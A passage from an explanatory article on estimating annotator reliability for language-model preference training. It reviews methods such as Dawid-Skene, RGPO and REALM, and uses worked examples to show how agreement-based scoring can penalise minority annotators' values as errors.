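| 6 | 99.8% | 90% | 95% |

Under Crowd-BT, the annotator still gets about one in ten obvious comparisons wrong, as someone who sometimes clicks without reading might. Under the rationality model, mistakes become rare when the difference is large, which better describes someone who is attentive but can't see fine distinctions.

If one response is better than the other by a known amount, the log-odds weight of an annotator's vote is their rationality β times that amount. One annotator with β = 2 therefore balances four with β = 0.5 who vote the other way. Only the ratios between annotators' β values can be estimated, because doubling every β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

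Giving each annotator a single β assumes that they are equally reliable on every subject. Liu and colleagues consider this restrictive and describe versions in which β varies with the type of prompt. They also describe one that predicts β from an annotator's demographic or background information, which would let group membership affect how much a person's choices count.

Developers can also use estimates of β to choose which annotators to ask. By the usual statistical measure, the information in an answer is β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the annotator picks A. When the responses are about equally good, an annotator with β = 2 provides 16 times as much information as one with β = 0.5. When A leads by 3 points, the less rational annotator provides almost four times as much as the other. The more rational annotator would almost certainly choose A, so their answer adds little,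 but how often the less rational one picks B helps developers estimate the size of the lead.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (July 2026) applied Dawid-Skene to language model training. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), assumes that every comparison has a "latent true preference", a hidden fact about which response is better. They write that this is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and only serves to combine conflicting judgments. The calculation still treats it as an answer key, because annotators who depart from it get lower reliability scores.

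RGPO codes each judgment as a preference for one response, a preference for the other, or a tie. It then uses the alternating steps described above to estimate a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator and the probability of each possible true preference. An annotator's reliability score is the average of the matrix's three diagonal entries. RGPO removes a comparison from training if its most probable true preference is a tie.

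This score measures more than the ability to pick the better response. Someone who never marks a tie gets zero for true ties and can't score above 0.67. If that person is right on 90% of the other comparisons, the score is (0.9 + 0 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.6. The confusion matrix also has no term for difficulty, although Huang and colleagues say that the score accounts for difficult comparisons. Someone who is given mostly hard comparisons can therefore appear less reliable than someone who is given easy ones.

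The remaining comparisons receive a consistency weight. RGPO adds up the reliability scores on each side, leaving out ties, and converts them to shares. If P is one side's share, the consistency is

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

This value, s, is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the shares are equal. The weight in the training objective is then ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1), where tanh is an S-shaped function and λ controls how sharply the weights differ. At the default, λ = 1, a unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two split among equally reliable annotators has a weight of 0.51. The weighting is therefore quite mild, since a unanimous comparison has at most about 76% more influence than an evenly split one.

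### Two datasets and many ties

Huang and colleagues used helpfulness judgments from two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, both experts and crowdworkers. The version of HelpSteer2 they used has 11,824 comparisons, which they describe as coming from six annotators. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, however, so they treated the first judgment in every record as coming from one annotator, the second as coming from another, and so on.

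The six positions received reliability scores from 0.479 to 0.699. Huang and colleagues argue that the positions carry useful information, because they also differ in average scores and in the gaps between the two responses. But such differences could come from how the records were ordered. Unless each position mostly belongs to the same people, its score is an average over everyone who occupied it and can't show which individuals are competent.

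MultiPref has real annotator identities, and the annotators' average reliability was 0.646. Some scored below 0.4, which Huang and colleagues attributed mainly to their having judged too few comparisons for the algorithm to estimate their competence reliably. A confusion matrix with three options has six independent numbers, so someone who has judged a dozen comparisons provides two judgments per number, compared with an average of about 31 per number across the dataset. A developer who dismissed annotators with low scores would therefore dismiss many people because they were new.

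RGPO classified 29% of comparisons in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 as ties, compared with 12% in each dataset under a simple vote. Huang and colleagues conclude that the simple vote often forces a choice on ambiguous comparisons. However, the inferred ties may include both comparisons where the responses are about equally good and comparisons where half the annotators strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other. The model allows only three possible true preferences, so a tie may be the best available explanation for either kind of divided vote.

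After RGPO's removals, 7,424 MultiPref comparisons were left for training, compared with 9,177 for the simple vote. Huang and colleagues report that training became faster and credit the cleaner, weighted signal. But the time per pass through the data fell by about 19%, as one would expect with 19% fewer comparisons.

### The gains from RGPO

Huang and colleagues trained two fairly small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO, each with and without RGPO. One of their benchmarks, Arena-Hard, consists of 500 difficult prompts, and the win rate is the percentage on which the model's answer beats that of an older version of GPT-4. The table shows the win rate without RGPO, then with it, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

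| Training | Llama, MultiPref | Qwen, MultiPref | Llama, HelpSteer2 | Qwen, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 74.4 | 36.9 | 74.4 |
| DPO | 43.7 → 46.6* | 78.2 → 77.1 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| SimPO | 36.1 → 37.6 | 82.8 → 85.2* | 6.1 → 26.1* | 56.7 → 64.9* |
| IPO | 51.9 → 53.1 | 81.3 → 80.9 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

There are 36 pairs of results, including those for two measures from another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. RGPO did better in 32, but only 15 of the gains were significant. It did slightly worse in the other four, all with Qwen. Two of these were on Arena-Hard after training on MultiPref, and two were in the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after training on HelpSteer2.

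Ten of the significant gains came with SimPO, six of them on HelpSteer2, where SimPO without RGPO had made both models worse. Llama's rise from 6.1% to 26.1% still left it well below the 36.9% it scored before any of this training. With DPO and IPO, only 5 of 24 differences were significant gains. RGPO seems to have helped most where a training method was failing, and elsewhere it usually helped a little.

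It is uncertain how much of this gain comes from judging annotators correctly. Huang and colleagues tested RGPO's components separately for Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref. With the inferred preferences but no consistency weights, the Arena-Hard win rate was 45.4%, so the preferences account for 1.7 of the 2.9 points gained. Inferring the preferences both reweights annotators and removes contested comparisons. A simpler filter based on annotators' own reports that they were unsure or guessing reached 45.2% without estimating anyone's reliability. It would be useful to also test removing the same number of comparisons based only on the raw split in annotators' votes.

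The gain also depends on λ. Across six settings from 0.5 to 3, the Arena-Hard win rate ranged from 44.3% to 46.6% and was highest at the default. Huang and colleagues list one random seed for training, so some of these differences may be random variation between runs.

### What a higher win rate can show

On both benchmarks, a language model judges which answer wins. Huang and colleagues name the GPT-4 versions that served as opponents but not the judge model. A higher win rate means the judge picked the trained model's answers over a fixed opponent's more often. The rise from 43.7% to 46.6% equals about 15 more wins on 500 prompts.

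It doesn't show that RGPO found the true preferences, or that the annotators with low scores were less competent. The judge has no access to the annotators' choices, and it may favour features that have little to do with quality, such as length, so AlpacaEval 2 also reports a win rate that corrects for length. When Huang and colleagues added RGPO to SimPO for Qwen on MultiPref, the raw win rate rose by 16 points and the corrected one by 7, which suggests that longer answers contributed to the rise.

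The result also can't show whether the model serves people who disagree, because each prompt has one judge and one winner. A developer could test the reliability scores by comparing them with annotators' results on questions that have known answers.

### REALM and tasks with two options

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, did make that kind of check. Their method trains a language model on classification and multiple-choice questions and estimates each annotator's expertise at the same time. It assumes that an annotator either answers as the model would or picks an option at random. With K options, the probability of a label is

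β × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − β) / K

Here β is the annotator's expertise and runs from 0 to 1, unlike the rationality parameter also written β. REALM requires a record of who gave each label, but it doesn't require several labels per question.

On three datasets with real annotators of very mixed quality, REALM was more accurate than every alternative in all 12 tests. In one dataset, annotators judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. With one label per comment, a 250-million-parameter model reached 92.4% accuracy with REALM and 84.7% with ordinary training. With all labels, REALM reached 93.5% and Dawid-Skene 91.6%. These tests favour methods that estimate reliability, because Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool from the annotators who agreed most and least with the answer key. On a fourth dataset, with trained annotators of similar quality, REALM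 made almost no difference.

They also simulated annotators whose accuracy they knew. In tests with three annotators on five sets of questions, REALM always ranked the annotators' expertise correctly. Its estimates were much worse on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics and the only one of the five with two options per question. By REALM's formula, an annotator who is right 90% of the time on two-option questions should have an expertise of 0.8. When the other two annotators were unreliable, REALM estimated only 0.28, which corresponds to being right 64% of the time. Under the log-odds rule, that would cut the annotator's weight from 2.20 to 0.58.

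With two options, a random guess is right half the time, which makes it harder to tell from an informed answer. The same labels can also have more than one explanation. If an annotator chooses A 82% of the time on a certain kind of question, the expertise could be 0.8 and the model's probability for A 0.9, or the expertise could be 1 and the probability 0.82. Short training may also have made the PIQA estimates worse, since Ghiasvand and colleagues found that estimates for reliable annotators became more accurate in longer runs.

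Preference data usually has two options per item, as PIQA and the Wikipedia comments task do, but REALM has not been tested on choices between responses. Its success with the Wikipedia comments suggests that weak accuracy estimates can still improve training, though they would be a poor basis for decisions about individual annotators. In the PIQA tests with three annotators, excluding everyone with an estimate below 0.5 would have removed even the best annotators.

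The simulations also show what happens when the majority is wrong. Annotators with an accuracy of 0.1 are wrong 90% of the time on a two-option question, though Ghiasvand and colleagues describe them as nearly random. When two of them and one reliable annotator labelled every PIQA question, training on Dawid-Skene's answers gave 35% accuracy, worse than guessing, while REALM reached 65%. The labels alone fit the reversed answers better, because two annotators then appear reliable instead of one. REALM probably avoided this because its language model could already answer some of the questions. This protection was limited, and REALM's accuracy fell to 44% in a test with one label per question and nine unreliable annotators alongside the reliable one.

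### One question with one answer

Annotators' competence can be estimated from their agreement only if they are all answering the same question and it has one correct answer. Dawid-Skene and RGPO assume a single true answer for each item. Crowd-BT and the rationality model assume a single set of rewards that all annotators perceive more or less clearly, and REALM compares all annotators with the predictions of a single model. Li and colleagues describe exceptions, including methods that allow several true answers, as when a book has several authors, and a method in which the true answer depends on who is asking.

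We can't tell from the votes whether this assumption holds. If the six comparisons in the worked example had been about tone, the same votes would have produced the same scores. Eli, whose taste differs from Ana's and Ben's, would have an estimated competence of 0.36, and the algorithm would count his preference for one response as evidence that the other was better.

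## When a difference in values is scored as an error

Eli's low score could have been bad luck, since it was based on only six comparisons. But if he likes a different tone from Ana and Ben, more comparisons would only make the algorithm more confident that he is unreliable. A larger example, in which we know what everyone wants, shows how large this effect can be.

### Seven annotators against three

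Suppose ten annotators judge a long series of comparisons. In 60% of them, one response gives the right dose and the other a wrong one. In the other 40%, both doses are right, but one response is gentle and the other blunt. Seven annotators (type A) want gentle answers and three (type B) want blunt ones. All ten are equally careful. Each picks the right dose 90% of the time and their preferred tone 90% of the time, with independent errors.

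The developer doesn't know the right answers or who wants which tone, and runs the simplified Dawid-Skene algorithm with one accuracy score per annotator. The algorithm starts from the majority vote, which favours the gentle response in about 93% of the tone comparisons (counting a tie as half). Type A annotators agree with the majority more often, so their weights rise, and within a few rounds the estimated answers are almost exactly type A's.

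By that standard, type A annotators are right 90% of the time. Type B annotators are right in 90% of the dose comparisons but only 10% of the tone comparisons, so their score is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The log-odds weights are 2.20 for type A and 0.32 for type B. One type A annotator outvotes six type B annotators, whose weights add up to 1.94. In the original group of ten, type B has no influence. The seven type A annotators can't split evenly, so one side always leads among them by at least one vote, worth 2.20, while the three type B annotators have a combined weight of only 0.97.

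Type B annotators also get the low weight on doses, where they are just as accurate as type A. Suppose one type A annotator and six type B annotators judge a comparison about a dose. An equal vote is right 99.7% of the time. The weighted vote always matches the type A annotator's choice, so it is right only 90% of the time. If all six type B annotators disagree with the type A annotator, the true odds are 59,049 to 1 that the six are right, but the algorithm still picks the type A annotator's answer.

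How much weight type B loses depends on how often the two types want different things:

| Share of comparisons about tone | Type B's score | Type B's weight | Type B votes needed to outvote one type A vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 3 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 7 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 100% | 0.10 | −2.20 | votes count in reverse |

In the last row, the algorithm treats a type B vote for a blunt answer as strong evidence that the gentle one is better. If the developer ignored annotators with negative weights, as Bai, Wang and colleagues recommend, the developer would drop type B's votes instead. Once the algorithm has settled on type A's answers, type B's score doesn't depend on the size of the minority. It would be 0.58 even if type B made up 45% of the pool.

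### What an equal vote preserves

Type A still wins about 93% of the tone comparisons when votes count equally, but the split in the votes shows that people disagree. On average, 66% of the ten votes go to the gentle response, compared with 90% for the right dose. A reward model trained on all ten votes would give the gentle response a lead of about 0.66 points and the right dose a lead of 2.20.

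Weighting removes most of this difference. The gentle response then gets 85% of the total weight, against 90% for the right dose, so a question of taste looks almost as settled as a question of fact. Dawid-Skene's own estimates are more extreme. If six type A annotators choose the gentle response and the other four annotators choose the blunt one, the algorithm puts the odds that gentle is right at about 22,000 to 1.

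The proportion helps only if the developer uses it. With the penalty strength from the earlier painkiller example, ordinary reinforcement learning would turn a 66% preference for gentle answers into a model that gives them more than 99% of the time. A developer who can see the split could let users choose a tone, or could train the model to ask them which they want, but the weighted data gives little reason to consider either.

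### Testing for a single answer key

Anthropologists face the same problem when they know neither the answers to a set of questions about a culture nor how much each informant knows. The model in *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) estimates both from the informants' responses. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* gives the example of medicinal plants, where people who know a lot tend to agree with each other, while people who know little tend not to.

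Cultural consensus theory has much in common with truth discovery, but it defines a correct answer as the one the culture holds to be correct. It therefore needs a group that shares one set of answers, and researchers are supposed to check for this before they interpret anyone's competence.

The average agreement rate isn't enough for that check. In the group of ten, two annotators agree 70% of the time on average, close to the 73% that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT. Ten annotators who shared one standard and had a competence of 0.82 would also agree about 70% of the time.

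Agreement rates are more informative. Two type A annotators agree 82% of the time, as do two type B annotators, while a mixed pair agrees 56% of the time. If type B annotators really had a competence of 0.58 and made independent errors, two of them would agree only 51% of the time. Careless people don't usually make the same choices, so the 82% agreement suggests that type B annotators share a standard of their own.

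Cultural consensus theory tests for this with factor analysis, which breaks a table of correlations between people into separate patterns, or factors. With two options that are right equally often, the correlation is 2 × agreement − 1, which gives 0.64 within each type and 0.128 between types. According to teaching notes from Lehigh University, one factor should dominate if there is one answer key, because the correlation between two people is then the product of their correlations with the key.

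An eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement a factor explains. By convention, the first should be at least three times the second. The analysis replaces each annotator's correlation with themselves, which is 1, with the part that other people's answers can explain, here 0.64. Since annotators of the same type have the same correlations, the ten-by-ten table reduces to two equations:

λa = 7 × 0.64a + 3 × 0.128b

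λb = 7 × 0.128a + 3 × 0.64b

Here λ is the eigenvalue, and a and b are the factor's loadings, which measure how strongly each type follows the pattern. The solutions for λ are 4.61 and 1.79. Their ratio is about 2.6, so the group fails the test, and the developer should not score everyone against a single key.

But the test misses smaller minorities. With eight type A annotators and two of type B, the ratio is 4.3 and the group passes, although the type B annotators would get the same low score of 0.58. Later work on the theory suggests a stricter threshold of perhaps 5 to 1, which would catch this case but not the original group of ten if only 20% of the comparisons were about tone. The ratio would then be 5.3, although a type B vote would have less than half the weight of a type A vote.

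Two groups that always want opposite things would also pass the test, because one factor can describe them both. Researchers therefore also require every loading on the first factor to be positive, but type B's loadings would be negative.

Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose checking more directly how well one answer key and one set of competence scores predict people's choices. In the example, a single key matches 90% of type A's choices but only 58% of type B's, while two keys would match 90% of everyone's. Differences in scores may also be due to chance. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) reports that the consensus model can find substantial differences in competence among equally competent people, and proposes a significance test.

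Preference data is often too sparse for these checks. The Lehigh notes quote the anthropologist Susan Weller's advice to use at least twenty questions, but two annotators in MultiPref share only about 2.4 comparisons on average. A developer who wants to run the checks would need to give all annotators a common set of items.

### Minority views in older datasets

Researchers who study hate speech and other subjective tasks have long known that majority labels can hide systematic disagreement. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured each annotator's agreement with the majority on eight tasks. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the task of recognising disgust in a text, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. A type B annotator would have a kappa of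 0.16 with type A's answers.

Low agreement doesn't show why people disagree, and Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that some of the disagreement is noise. They also compared demographic groups on one task, judging whether a text was positive or negative. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, and Black annotators had 0.37. The gap was statistically significant but small next to the standard deviation within each group, about 0.26. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. Most of the variation in agreement was therefore between individuals within these groups.

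A reliability score based on agreement also depends on who is in the pool. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that older adults can have distinct views on ageing, while most crowdworkers are younger. In such a pool, older annotators would tend to get lower scores on questions about ageing, which concern them most.

A minority may also know more than the majority. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Waseem, in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about what counts as hate speech. The crowdworkers, who were less experienced, were more likely to apply the label. The activists may have recognised harmless uses of language that the crowdworkers misread, or they may have drawn the line in a different place. An agreement-based method can't distinguish these explanations, and if crowdworkers outnumber activists, it will score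 the activists as less reliable in either case.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of the group a statement targets are usually well placed to judge whether it is harmful, because they are the most affected and are likely to have the most relevant experience. The first reason is about stake, how much a person gains or loses by the decision, and would still apply if they were no more accurate than anyone else. The second is about competence, and would justify giving their judgments more weight only if their experience made them more accurate.

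"When the Majority Is Wrong" (Fleisig et al., 2023) describes a model that predicts which group a text targets and how members of that group would rate its offensiveness. Adding information about annotators cut the average error in predicting an individual's rating from 0.88 to 0.69 on a five-point scale. Demographic details alone reduced the error to 0.79, as did survey answers alone about people's experiences and opinions of online content. Since the survey was as useful as demographics, developers may not need to ask for as much sensitive information.

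### Recent tests of reliability scores

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, ran a simulation much like the example above. They created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and had them choose between two labels for 500 items. They varied how often the groups held opposite views and how often annotators ignored their own group's view and answered at random. They then tried to recover each group's true labels with a majority vote, Dawid-Skene and three other methods that estimate reliability.

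All five methods recovered the majority's labels well and did worse on the minority's as disagreement increased. This is partly unavoidable, because these methods produce only one answer per item. The estimates of reliability also became less accurate. For MACE, a widely used relative of Dawid-Skene, the correlation between estimated and true competence was 0.58. The correlation was similar in both groups, but the minority could still have been penalized, because lowering every minority annotator's score by the same amount wouldn't change the correlation within that group.

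Ivey and colleagues propose a model that lets each group have its own correct answer and scores annotators against their own group's. Its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with true competence. In the example, this approach would give both types a score of 0.90. But small groups need many more judgments. With five judgments per item, the model recovered 92% of the minority's labels when the minority was 30% of the pool. For a 10% minority, even 15 judgments per item were not enough to reach that level. If annotators are assigned at random, 59% of items with five judgments will have none from a 10% minority.

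On real data, estimating separate labels by gender, age, race or education helped a model predict how different groups rate politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that people disagreed about offensiveness for reasons unrelated to those categories. The right groups may not be demographic, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead clusters annotators by how often they agree.

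A developer who uses separate answer keys must also decide what to train on. Liu and colleagues list four options: an average reward, a reward for each subgroup, a reward for each person, and a compromise that works across groups. They regard the choice among these as the central statistical challenge when annotators differ.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested reliability scores on real annotators. Of the 22 datasets they considered, only two were suitable, because they needed data that still included people whom earlier researchers had identified as spammers, annotators who don't make a genuine effort. In the first dataset, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated the safety of 350 items. In the second, 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, answered a survey about their own opinions. The researchers ranked annotators by MACE, by average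 kappa with other annotators, and by CrowdTruth, a score that accounts for ambiguous items. They then removed people from the bottom of each ranking.

In the crowdworker survey, no cutoff identified spammers more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a sincere person lowers accuracy as much as removing a spammer raises it, so at least half of those removed at any cutoff must have been sincere. In the safety dataset, MACE and kappa helped when they removed few annotators, and worked best at 2% to 4%. Beyond about 5%, every method moved the average ratings further from those of the sincere annotators. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that the methods often remove people who disagree instead of spammers.

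Most spammers' answers were distributed much like everyone else's. Those who stood out usually repeated a single answer, which made them less random than sincere annotators. Someone who marks every item "not harmful" will often agree with the majority if most items are harmless.

That finding may only partly apply to comparisons. When responses appear in random order, an annotator who always clicks the left one agrees with others about half the time and gets a low score. But someone who always picks the longer response without reading could agree with others often enough to look reliable. The evidence is also limited to two datasets, and the original researchers may have misclassified some of the spammers. The study shows a penalty for sincere dissent, but it doesn't compare scores by demographic group, so it doesn't show a penalty for belonging to any particular group.

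### When several answers are acceptable

A developer can also lose information even when annotators don't disagree. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses, and three people marked each response as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people. A developer who keeps only the most popular response as the training target discards the other acceptable ones.

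The 79% figure mainly reflects how willing participants were to accept responses, and doesn't show that the accepted responses represented distinct points of view. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had marked responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support.

The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Chua and colleagues also give the date of Malaysia's independence as an illustration. Two answers are defensible, 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

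The study didn't estimate anyone's reliability, but its design exposes a problem for methods that do. Annotators who must pick one response will produce a winner even if they would have accepted both. Someone who regularly picks the less popular of two acceptable answers then gets a low reliability score, even if they never chose a bad one.

The participants didn't fall into fixed camps either, and national surveys show similar variation within groups. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 73% of Malay respondents supported continued privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous peoples. More than a quarter did not, so scoring Malay annotators against a single answer key would count many of them as mistaken about their own group's view.

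### Telling dissent from carelessness

Reliability scores can be defended on the grounds that some dissenters really are careless. The two datasets with known spammers suggest that this is common, since spammers made up 15% of annotators in one and 19% in the other. A developer who kept everyone to protect minority views would also keep a lot of meaningless clicks. But the developer can look for evidence of carelessness other than how often an annotator disagrees with the majority.

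Compare a type B annotator with a careless one who judges every comparison, whether about dose or tone, with the same low accuracy by type A's standard:

| Evidence | Type B annotator | Careless annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Matches type A's answers overall | 58% | 58% |
| Picks the right dose | 90% | 58% |
| Picks the gentle response | 10% | 58% |
| Agrees with another annotator of the same kind | 82% | 51% |

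Test questions about doses separate the type B annotator from the careless one most clearly. On a test of 20 such questions, the type B annotator would average 18 correct answers and the careless one between 11 and 12. The questions must have answers that don't depend on taste, or the test will again score a difference in values as an error.

The pattern of an annotator's disagreements is also informative. Type B's disagreements are concentrated in comparisons about tone, while the careless annotator's are spread evenly. Agreement among dissenters is weaker evidence, because people who copy each other, or who all pick the longer response, will also agree. Fleisig and colleagues recommend looking at other signs of effort, such as time spent on each item and how often earlier clients accepted the person's work. Repeat questions can reveal people who answer at random. Written reasons take longer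 to collect but can show that an annotator read the responses and what they valued in them.

Some disagreement comes from the format of the task rather than from values or carelessness. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge the same pairs of AI responses in two ways: by choosing between them and by rating each one separately. Counting "no preference" as a third option, the students' choices matched the preferences implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students' choices matched each other (59%). Few items were ambiguous in both formats. An annotator's low score may therefore reflect the format of the task as much as the annotator.

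If the developer can separate factual comparisons from questions of taste, it can solve the two-group problem by estimating competence from the dose comparisons alone and using those weights only for doses. Both types of annotator then get a weight of 2.20. On tone, the developer can count annotators equally and keep the proportions who prefer each answer. For comparisons that mix fact and taste, such as the blunt warning about tablets, it would have to ask annotators for their reasons.

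## Screening annotators by their own consistency

An annotator's consistency is how often they give the same judgment when the same or an equivalent item comes up again. Measuring it requires no answer key or comparison with other annotators, so it can reveal careless annotators without treating anyone's taste as wrong. The type B annotators in the earlier example scored low on agreement with others, but they chose blunt answers as steadily as type A chose gentle ones, so a consistency check would treat both types alike.

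*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites Krippendorff's division of reliability into stability, reproducibility and accuracy, which roughly match consistency, agreement and competence. Researchers seldom measure stability. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count that found it reported in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology.

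Annotators can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. When they rated pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the first. But agreement between annotators on overall similarity was 0.37, on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

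### What a repeated comparison reveals

Suppose an annotator has a settled view on each comparison, and each answer independently matches that view with probability p. The annotator's two answers to the same comparison then match as often as the answers of two people who each have a competence of p:

consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving this for p gives

p = ½ × (1 + √(2 × consistency − 1))

An annotator who gives the same answer on 82% of repeated comparisons therefore has a p of 0.9. Both types in the earlier example would score 82%, while the careless annotator, with a p of 0.58, would score 51%. If the developer repeats 20 comparisons and requires at least 14 matches, about 5% of annotators with a p of 0.9 fail and about 7% of the careless ones pass. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items in between.

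Memory inflates the score. Someone with a p of 0.7 should repeat 58% of their answers, but if they remember half of their first answers and copy them, they repeat 79%, which the formula converts to a p of 0.88. A longer gap between the two rounds and reversing the order of the responses both help. Reversal also exposes annotators who always click the left response, because they contradict themselves every time, but it doesn't expose those who always pick the longer one.

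Annotators who consistently misread the instructions also pass this screen. If the developer uses "helpful" to mean "informative" but an annotator takes it to mean "comforting", the annotator can be perfectly consistent while judging responses on the wrong quality.

The formula also assumes that p is the same for every comparison. Someone who slightly prefers response A, and would pick it 60% of the time, repeats their answer 52% of the time. Random answers repeat 50% of the time, so on close calls a careful person with a weak preference is hard to distinguish from someone who answers at random without reading.

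Experts also contradict themselves. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts tagged errors in descriptions of video clips and later tagged some of them again. For the eight most common Italian error types, Cohen's kappa between the two passes ranged from 0.19 to 0.66. Kappa was lowest for missing names, an error type that depends little on taste, although that figure is based on only 26 instances.

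### Contradictory ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked with language models and rated the responses. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), they used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and could not see the underlying scores of 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), by Li, Mire and colleagues, 100 people in the United States rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer would be.

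Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. They report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

These rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. The annotator had rated the same response twice in only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs. Most of the other pairs were different responses to the same prompt, which people may have good reason to rate differently. A robustness check on PRISM lists 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold, instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent. The rate barely changes as the threshold moves from loosely similar prompts to identical ones, as one would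 expect if most of the rating gaps came from differences between responses.

In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts. When Ghafouri and colleagues examined these seven pairs more closely, they judged that in four of them, one prompt is more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings, the annotator had rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. They found strong contradictions in 78 of the 673 pairs of ratings (11.6%). In 47 of these, the annotator's ratings of two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. In the other 31, the annotator rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

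People can also disagree about whether two prompts are equivalent. In one pair, both prompts ask how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one annotator rated them 100 and 0. But the average ratings were 80 and 65, so annotators as a group seem to have seen a difference in the wording that the researchers considered unimportant.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The strictest test in PRISM covers 44 cases in which an annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10 on one occasion, 50 on another and 100 on a third.

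Ghafouri and colleagues explain such cases with ideas from the study of public opinion and decision-making. In 1964, Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers, which suggested that many had no opinion to report. Answers given without an opinion are called non-attitudes. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems most relevant. For example, people may choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate. Two further types are confusion about the task and real views that have not settled.

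| Type | Cases | Example of contradictory scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement |

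The researchers classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases about opinions, values or creative tasks. They see this pattern as support for their categories, but it is largely built in, because they classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Only 4 of the 44 cases concerned values. The researchers examined only contradictory ratings, so they can't say how common non-attitudes are.

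The same greeting may also have received different scores because it appeared alongside different responses. PRISM participants rated up to four models' responses to their opening prompt, so a greeting might deserve 100 next to three poor replies and 50 next to a warmer one. Someone who used the slider to rank the responses in front of them would look inconsistent across conversations even if their preferences never changed. Converting these ratings into comparisons within each conversation would keep the ranking and remove the apparent contradiction.

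### Less consistent annotators and more permissive ratings

Each person in PluriHarms rated each prompt once, so Ghafouri and colleagues needed a different measure to study the effects of inconsistency on harm ratings. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated the variance of each person's ratings within a theme. They then divided this by the variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across all prompts, which the researchers treat as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

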